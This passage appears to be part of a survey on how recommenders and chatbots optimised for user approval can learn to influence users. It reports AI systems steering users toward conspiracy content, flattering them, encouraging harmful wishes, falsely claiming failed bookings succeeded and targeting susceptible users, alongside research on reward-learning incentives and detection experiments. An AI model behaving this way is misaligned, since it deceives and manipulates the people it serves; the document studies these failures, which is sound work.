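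As with the A/B test of short videos, random assignment would show that B caused the improvement, but not how. Holding back some of B's clicks for a final test wouldn't show how either, because those clicks come from the same readers.

The unit tests suggest that the risk grows with the number of versions compared and how often one is selected. A company that compares two versions a year would then face less risk than one whose software tries thousands of variants, though the simulations can't show where real companies fall between these extremes.

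Repeated retraining can reward influence in another way. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider recommenders that choose one video at a time but predict a long-term result, such as the length of the whole session. They cite YouTube's 2016 system as an example.

Suppose a short trailer makes people want to watch a long documentary. At first the app rarely follows the trailer with the documentary, so the trailer seems to lead to short sessions. After retraining, the app offers the documentary to people who have seen the trailer. Sessions that include the trailer then get longer, so after the next retraining the app shows the trailer more often. The app now makes people want the documentary and then offers it to them, though no part of the software planned two steps ahead.

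Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions and a stable environment, this process converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. Real platforms rarely meet those conditions. Their predictions are noisy, their users and videos keep changing, and they often rearrange recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has studied how much these factors limit influence in practice.

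### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Reinforcement learning can reward influence more directly because it usually adds up reward over many steps. Researchers typically describe such problems with a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how actions change the situation, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, by adding the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods, and anything else that affects their judgments. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

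Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. The table shows how he rates each action in each state:

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before influence | −100 | 10 |
| After influence | 100 | −100 |

Recommenders that learn from clicks get each judgment from the user as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective real-time reward:

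$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $\theta_t$ is Bob's cognitive state. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. With a horizon of one, doing nothing earns 10 and showing the content earns −100. With a horizon of two, doing nothing earns 20 and showing the content both times earns 0. With a horizon of three, doing nothing earns 30, but showing the content every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For horizons of three or more, the best policy by this measure is to keep showing Bob the content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

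Behavioral validation would also favor that policy. Bob's −100 appears only once, at the beginning. After the first step, he gives every recommendation the highest rating he can, so a model that predicts his enthusiasm will be right every time.

Even if the ratings are accurate, concluding that Bob is better off assumes that a rating of 100 from the later Bob can make up for a rating of −100 from the earlier one. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Making the earlier Bob's objection stronger doesn't settle the matter, because if he could lower his rating to −10,000 to protect himself, the later Bob could raise his own to 10,000 in response.

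We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is good. Carroll and colleagues give an example with exactly the same ratings as Bob's, in which an AI trainer nudges a woman named Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired and welcomes them once she has energy. Many people who would object to what happened to Bob would approve of Diana's trainer, or at least be unsure about it.

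In another example, real-time reward favors influence that the person never wants. Before being influenced, the person rates the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0. Afterward, they rate everything 20 points higher, at 25 and 20, so they prefer to be left alone in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone gives a total reward of only 50, while influencing them nine times and then stopping gives 185, because the influence raises all their later ratings.

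Real-time reward is only one of eight candidate objectives Carroll and colleagues compare. They also argue that training on user feedback can give language models similar incentives.

### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case suggests that even if influence lowers reward at first, the gains will eventually exceed the loss if it raises later rewards even slightly. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems in which the person has two possible reward functions, actions have predictable results and influence is permanent. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average reward after influencing the person than it ever could without influence, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies by real-time reward involve influence.

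Bob can recover, so he doesn't strictly fit the theorem, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, influencing him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later step. Two later steps make up the loss. If the gain were only 0.1 points per step, it would take 1,100. Under the theorem, influence eventually produces a higher total, but this could take three recommendations or several years. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a real system might never find.

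A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Suppose a reader gives an honest headline 2 points and a clickbait headline 3, but clickbait disappoints her so much that she gives every later headline 0.5. A system with a horizon of one headline will choose clickbait. With a horizon of four, it can get 8 points from honest headlines and at most 4.5 if it starts with clickbait, so it will choose an honest headline.

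According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for building a compulsive habit in users over many visits. Developers who adjust the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another.

### The debate over user tampering

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to polarize its users, though nobody had programmed it to. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this behavior "user tampering". The simulated users became more polarized when they saw opposing political views, as people had in a 2018 field study. It is unclear how often real recommenders learn to shape their users in such ways.

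Sparr went further and trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, to show how someone might use such methods in the future. Sparr says the work isn't meant to prove that this kind of tampering is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

Simulations like these show that a learning method will exploit a way to influence users if the researchers build one in. They don't establish that real users can be influenced in the same way, and the eight-week persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that the effect may be weak, at least in politics. Still, a platform with millions of users can detect and select for effects too small to notice in an experiment with a few thousand people.

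### Learning rules that a system can't steer

Some researchers have looked for ways to remove the reward for influence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explained that a system that acts on some values while still learning which values to follow has an incentive to manipulate what it learns. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives the example of a drink-selling robot whose reward depends on whether customers have wristbands. The robot hands out wristbands to everyone to earn more from selling them drinks.

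The blog post *reward function learning the value function* compares two instructions for a system that doesn't know what is right. One is to consult a read-only list, and the other is to consult a list it can also edit. Asking a person is like consulting the editable list if the system can influence the person's answer.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, make this distinction precise with a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child will accept whichever answer comes first, "banker" or "doctor", as settling what to aim for. Banking is the easier goal and will earn the child 10 points, while medicine will earn 1. The learning rule is always the same, but its properties depend on what the parents would say:

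| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The odds stay at 50–50, but the answer may differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |

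In the first case, the child isn't really learning anything, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. A child who wants the most points will ask the mother. A process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function that the learner should expect, on average, to end up with. If $h$ is a complete record of what the learner did and observed, and $e(h)$ is the average reward function it infers from that record, then

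$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. The condition must also hold from any point partway through.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Some fact about the world determines the right reward function, or at least its probability, and the learner's actions can only help it discover that fact:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

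Here $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is one way the world could be. The middle case in the table fails this test. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, asking the mother makes banking certainly right, and asking the father makes medicine certainly right. No fact about the parents can make both certain, so the child's choice of whom to ask must have helped create the answer.

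Riggable learning can also lead to waste. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career results, and knows both parents' answers in advance. The child will still ask her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never incurs this kind of certain loss. For every riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes the best policy incur it.

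### Why fair odds are not enough

A chess example shows how a system can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin flip decides whether a program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. If it then plays White, it is rewarded when Black wins.

The chance of ending up with a reward for a White victory is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But in every game, the swap rewards the program for losing, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will make the swap.

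Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards and therefore the same best behavior, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. This is less reassuring than it may sound, because in the example of the child whose parents answer independently, the uninfluenceable process needs a reward function that neither parent would recognize as their advice. When both would say banker, the reward has to be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

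### Basing the goal on what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a designer tells a system to maximize the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper and put in an envelope an hour from now. The system could write the function itself. If the instruction instead refers to the function that was already in the envelope an hour ago, or to the one someone would have written if the system had never been turned on, the system can't change which function that is. It can still tamper with the envelope, but it won't learn anything about what would otherwise have been inside by doing so.

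To test the method, the researchers put the career example on a small grid. A simulated agent could walk to money, worth 10 points to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move generally took away 0.1 points. The father was one square away, and the mother was two squares away in the other direction. The standard agent gave each career a 50% chance of being the right one until it reached a parent.

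The counterfactual agent instead pursued whatever career the mother would have named if it had walked straight to her. The researchers treated this as the correct goal and used it to calculate both agents' true scores:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
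| Both doctor | Take the money without asking anyone | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Ask the father and follow his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes time asking a question whose answer is already certain, because banking counts as its goal only after the visit. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent would tell it to pursue the less rewarding career. As long as it doesn't ask, it can count half the value of the money as reward.

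The middle two rows show how model selection can go wrong. A developer who compared the agents' own scores would choose the standard agent both times, 4.9 to 0.9 and 5.2 to 5.0, even though it is the worse agent by the true scores. But in the third row, its true score depends on the researchers' decision to make the mother the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have been right to ask him.

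### What this would take with real people

Developers can test for riggable learning with an experiment. In the earlier autoplay example, the developers' estimates for the two randomly assigned groups differed because of the default. An app that treats each user's setting as a choice can therefore control its own estimate if it can also set the default.

The app could still have been influencing people even if the two estimates had matched. Suppose half of new listeners prefer jazz and half prefer pop, and the app's routine makes the jazz listeners prefer pop and the pop listeners prefer jazz. Every listener's taste changes, but the average estimate stays the same, as in the chess example. Developers could detect the swap only if they knew what each listener liked before using the app.

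The app can't influence a record of earlier choices, provided the developers store it securely and no earlier version of the app shaped those choices. But the record may be incomplete or out of date, and a system that uses nothing else can't learn that a listener has since started to like opera.

The counterfactual version would let the goal change as the listener would have changed without the app. But nobody can observe how someone who has used the app for a year would have changed without it. Developers would have to estimate this from other people or with a model. If they trained the model on choices that the app had influenced, the check would be circular again.

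They would also have to define the question precisely. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even the instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". For a music app, "what the listener would have wanted" could mean what they would have played, said in a survey, or chosen after hearing more music. Survey wording can also change people's answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found when they asked people to compare driving routes.

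Another difficulty is that people need to be able to correct the system, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. For example, an app could discourage readers from pressing a "show me less crime" button. Removing the button would prevent this, but readers would lose a direct way to say that the app has misjudged them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable", and the blog post about the editable list similarly proposes accepting a little manipulation in exchange for a lot of useful learning.

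A perfectly uninfluenceable process would remove the advantage of changing people to get an easier goal, but an app could still change them by accident, such as by moving a reader from 40% to 64%. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction between having no incentive to change people's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. They often favor the first because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

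The company's own choices must follow the same rule as the software. Suppose it trains 20 versions of its news app on a secure record of what readers chose before launch, then keeps the version whose readers click most over the next month. Although no version could change the record it learned from, each could change how much its readers clicked, which is what the company used to decide which version to keep.

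## When chatbots are judged by the approval of the people they advise

Chatbot companies measure approval by users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and whether they keep using the chatbot. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such signals can affect ChatGPT at two stages. During training, they can form part of the reward, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers users liked. Before release, the company A/B tests the new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage.

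A release test like this catches a fault only if the fault lowers approval. If training has made a model better at pleasing people in ways that do them no good, the model will score higher on the test. The news company that kept whichever version got the most clicks had the same problem, but a chatbot can also argue for its own answers.

### Hearts as a reward and a release test

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on an answer, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million conversations to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. The researchers recommend using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on safety,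 accuracy and helpfulness.

They then used the same score as a training reward and compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

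The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Much of the change was toward a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a side effect, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Han and colleagues noticed this because they read the conversations. The score was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so a release test based on it alone could easily miss an increase in errors.

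### How an answer can change its own rating

In the goodbye example, the chatbot found a phrase that correlated with approval. An answer can also gain approval by changing what the user believes.

Suppose a woman is 60% sure that her sister insulted her on purpose. She asks a chatbot, which tells her that the insult was clearly deliberate, and by the end of the conversation she is 90% sure. If her chance of giving a thumbs-up equals her confidence that the answer is right, that chance is now 90%, but it would have been 60% if she had judged the answer by her initial belief. The answer raised its own chance of approval by 30 points, even though the chatbot had no new information about the sister.

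Her approval should also rise if she asks why her computer program crashes and the explanation convinces her because it is correct. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether an answer convinced her for that reason. She can check the explanation by running the program, but she may never find out what her sister meant.

People usually rate advice before they have experienced its results, and their ratings can't reflect what they don't see, such as a booking that failed in the background.

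### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early controlled demonstration of where this can lead. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot with existing safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. They designed these users to reward bad behavior in four settings:

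| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the harmful choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
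| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and give it to them, while treating everyone else properly. If such a chatbot misled all of those users and nobody else, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

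Paid raters are harder to target in this way than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater but can draw on its whole conversation with a user.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behavior fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudge users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

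Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery) often didn't change after the harmful training. Adding safety examples improved some scores but didn't fix the behavior.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful advice, but it can't show how many real users would reward it. The researchers also call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. Meta's later test involved real users and found much milder changes, in tone and farewells. But Meta also rewarded its chatbot separately for helpfulness and safety.

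### How strongly people prefer agreement

Later work has looked for a preference for agreement in the data companies train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade answers in three public datasets by how far they validated what the user had said. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a site that compares chatbots, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table shows how the answer people preferred compared with the alternative:

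| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred agreement only slightly on average, and often when the user deserved it, such as by getting a fact right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' role matters. Someone comparing chatbots on an open site may pick the answer they like, which is close to what a thumbs-up measures.

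A small average preference for sycophantic answers can have a large effect once training optimizes for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 20 of them flatter the user. If eight of the ten top-scoring answers are flattering, training that favors those ten will push the model toward flattery, even if the other 12 flattering answers score badly.

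Models can also learn to agree with people from training that doesn't involve approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer to a multiple-choice question, even models trained only to predict text moved toward that answer, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected to their answers, these text-only models largely kept them, while every version with later training gave them up more often. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that approval alone is responsible.

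### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

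The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Another change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a later study of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

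Before launch, scores on OpenAI's internal tests were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The episode is good evidence that a model can win users' approval while getting worse by its makers' standards. It is weaker evidence of circular validation, because OpenAI didn't report whether the model had changed what its test users believed or wanted. Those users may have enjoyed flattery all along, in which case the A/B test measured their taste correctly and the mistake was to treat that taste as sufficient. OpenAI also published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down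 data from the effects of the other changes.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to stop a launch even when A/B results look good. The last change matters most here because it lets OpenAI act on other evidence when it conflicts with user approval. OpenAI also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. Volunteers may notice problems, but their ratings may not represent those of other users, as the emotional-support experiments by Shi and colleagues showed.

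### Approval in conversations that could mislead people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A change in behavior or the loss of a skill isn't enough, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

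A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives these rates for severe cases in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
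| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on it for moral judgments as a matter of course | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. The chatbot most often put users' beliefs at risk by endorsing something they already thought, and rarely by outright fabrication. In most cases users had asked for the kind of response they received, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?"

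To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When conversations contained signs that the potential had become real, approval fell well below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, and regretted it. But approval stayed above average if users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

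We can't infer from the low ratings how most people feel after acting on a chatbot's advice. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Someone who was pleased with the outcome, or who never came back to complain, wouldn't be in this group.

The high ratings for false beliefs are closer to circular validation. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy will probably think the chatbot was right to confirm it. Their thumbs-up then depends on a belief the chatbot helped create or strengthen, just as the woman's rating depended on what the chatbot had told her about her sister.

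These data are observational, so they can't show that the chatbot's behavior caused the higher approval. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who look for validation may also rate more generously, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next.

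People may also want to defer. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors and children to parents. Someone tired of a decision may be glad to have it made for them and still be glad a year later. Their high approval would then accurately reflect what they want.

The researchers also tested whether a model that Anthropic trained to predict human preferences would favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model select the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So this preference model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't reward disempowerment in the way that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it did little to prevent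 it either.

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### A loop that includes everyone

A company usually trains one chatbot on feedback from many people and then gives it to all of them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

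In the model, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement. The chatbot combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and they count it again in the next round because the chatbot uses their new estimates in its next announcement.

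Whether this matters depends on trust. Let $N$ be the number of participants including the chatbot, $\lambda_1$ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. The group locks in if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which a piece of evidence is multiplied each time it goes from the chatbot to the people and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, it is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so repeated evidence fades and the group eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so old evidence counts four times as much after each round trip. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the old evidence increasingly outweighs them. The group becomes more and more certain of a number that depends mostly on its early errors, and the probability that it ever reaches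 the truth is zero.

A company with millions of users won't necessarily exceed the threshold, because the weights may change as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the chatbot gets from elsewhere, both of which could pull a group back toward the truth.

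The researchers next simulated the loop by having 100 copies of a small language model express opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" that actually summarized their own views. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. This is less surprising than it would be with people, because the copies shared one underlying model and had instructions about how much to trust the authority.

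The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models on a free website. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about a year of these conversations, from 167,062 users. They arranged the concepts people mentioned in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. Their main measure covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

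The researchers then checked whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change at the switch would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. But over the whole period, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 conversations.

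For the most active 1% of users, the researchers also compared each person's conversations before and after the switches. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

This is some evidence that model updates narrowed what people wrote about, but much weaker evidence for the proposed loop. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse others, and either could change what people use it for. The messages also show which subjects came up, but not what people believed about them. Qiu and colleagues describe the finding as early-stage and call for randomized experiments.

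### What individual users do over time

A population's behavior can change even if no individual's does. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found mostly small changes in individual users. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Changes in the population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently from earlier users.

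A developer who saw only the population trend could therefore conclude that the chatbot had changed its users, when in fact different people had replaced them. User turnover could also explain the overall trends in WildChat. It is less likely to explain a change in trend on the day of an update, unless the update attracted different users, and it doesn't explain the results of comparisons within individuals.

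Patterns found in WildChat may also not hold for ordinary users, because its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users and many of its conversations look like automated requests. The dataset identifies people only by a hashed IP address, which can split one person into several or merge several into one.

One result from Copilot fits the idea of narrowing. Over time, users reduced the number of purposes and subjects they used the chatbot for by roughly 10–30%. In WildChat, though, less active users widened their range of uses, and the most active showed no significant change. A narrower range could also mean that people had learned what the chatbot was good for.

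The Copilot study measured how people used a chatbot, not what they valued or believed. Someone could ask about politics equally often all year while their political views changed. Opposite changes in different users could also cancel out in the averages. The study makes it unlikely that users' habits were rapidly transformed, at least with a 2024 chatbot, but it doesn't test whether their beliefs converged.

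Habits may also form too early for such a comparison to detect. Hicke and Tomlinson report that *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a parallel analysis of WildChat, found that people's ways of phrasing requests take shape within their first three to five conversations. Heavy Copilot users stood out from the start, which suggests they brought many of their habits with them. But if a chatbot shapes a habit in the first few conversations, a developer who starts recording later will see steady behavior and could mistake it for the user's original preference.

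## Experiments that separate accurate inference from influence

A developer who starts recording people's behavior after a system has shaped it can't fix the problem by recording for longer. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some explanations of behavior can't be told apart by observation alone, however long it lasts. To separate them, an observer has to change something and see how people respond.

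### Why watching is not enough

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as playlists, without knowing how often each one turns out well. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for every playlist from their beliefs, based on experience so far, and picks the playlist with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, is a standard way to balance familiar options against unfamiliar ones. The observer sees which playlists the user picks but not how they turn out.

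Suppose the user has a fixed perceptual bias. They recognize 75% of good outcomes as good, and mistake 15% of bad outcomes for good ones. A playlist that turns out well 20% of the time will then seem to turn out well 27% of the time:

$$0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80 \times 0.15 = 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27$$

An unbiased user whose playlist really does turn out well 27% of the time has the same chance of recording a success as the biased user, so their beliefs develop in the same way. If all the other playlists match like this, the two users produce every possible sequence of choices with the same probability. A method that flags the biased user 80% of the time must therefore also flag the unbiased user 80% of the time. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

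A bias like this can reverse which option people prefer. One simulated user recognized only 30% of good outcomes and mistook 80% of bad ones for good. To this user, an option that works 90% of the time seems to work 35% of the time, while one that works 10% of the time seems to work 75% of the time. The user will come to favor the worse option, and an app that treats choices as preferences will recommend more of it.

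The theorem concerns a bias people already have, not a change an app has caused, and it assumes the observer doesn't know how often the options really turn out well. But the developers of the news app are in a similar position, because clicks alone don't show whether the app changed the reader.

### Making an option fail on purpose

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias. The surer a user with this bias is that a playlist is good, the more likely they are to perceive a bad outcome as a good one. An observer can detect the bias by making the playlist fail repeatedly. An unbiased user notices and gives up on the playlist, but a user with strong confirmation bias keeps picking it because they perceive most of the failures as successes.

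In one set of simulations, an observer who could force the user to keep playing the same playlist identified the bias with 95% accuracy after about 16 failures. When users could choose freely, and the playlist failed only when they picked it, the observer needed 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy. Unbiased users experienced only about 10 failures on average in this version, because they soon switched to something else.

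The test can be useless if the bias is fixed. Suppose a user overlooks some good outcomes but never mistakes a bad one for a good one. Every planned failure then looks like a failure to both this user and the matching unbiased user, so their choices remain identical. The user in the 27% example does mistake some bad outcomes for good ones, and would perceive about 15 successes in 100 planned failures, where an unbiased user would perceive none. Planned failures therefore provide some information about that user's bias, but Biechy and colleagues leave open how many it would take to identify it.

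Even 16 failures in a row would frustrate most people, and many would stop using the service. The test also deceives unbiased users into thinking that a good playlist is bad. A user who persists isn't necessarily biased, since someone who has enjoyed a playlist for years could reasonably blame a run of failures on a glitch. Biechy and colleagues say that developers should never fabricate outcomes for real users. They recommend low-stakes tests with consenting participants, using evidence the participants can check.

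### Comparing readers with people the app never reached

Developers can run experiments without deceiving anyone by varying who gets the system and when. The simplest experiment keeps a holdout group of people off the system, or off one version of it, for comparison.

In the crime-story example, the retrained model correctly predicts that readers will click on 64% of the crime stories they see. Suppose that before launch the company had randomly assigned some readers to a holdout group, which gets a plain page that doesn't favor any topic, and that these readers click on 40%. The model's error is then zero for readers who use the app and 24 points for the holdout group. Because the assignment was random, the app must have caused most or all of the gap. If the holdout readers had also clicked on 64%, the company would have good evidence that the prediction was right before the app had any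 influence.

The experiment measures influence, but it doesn't show whether the influence was good.

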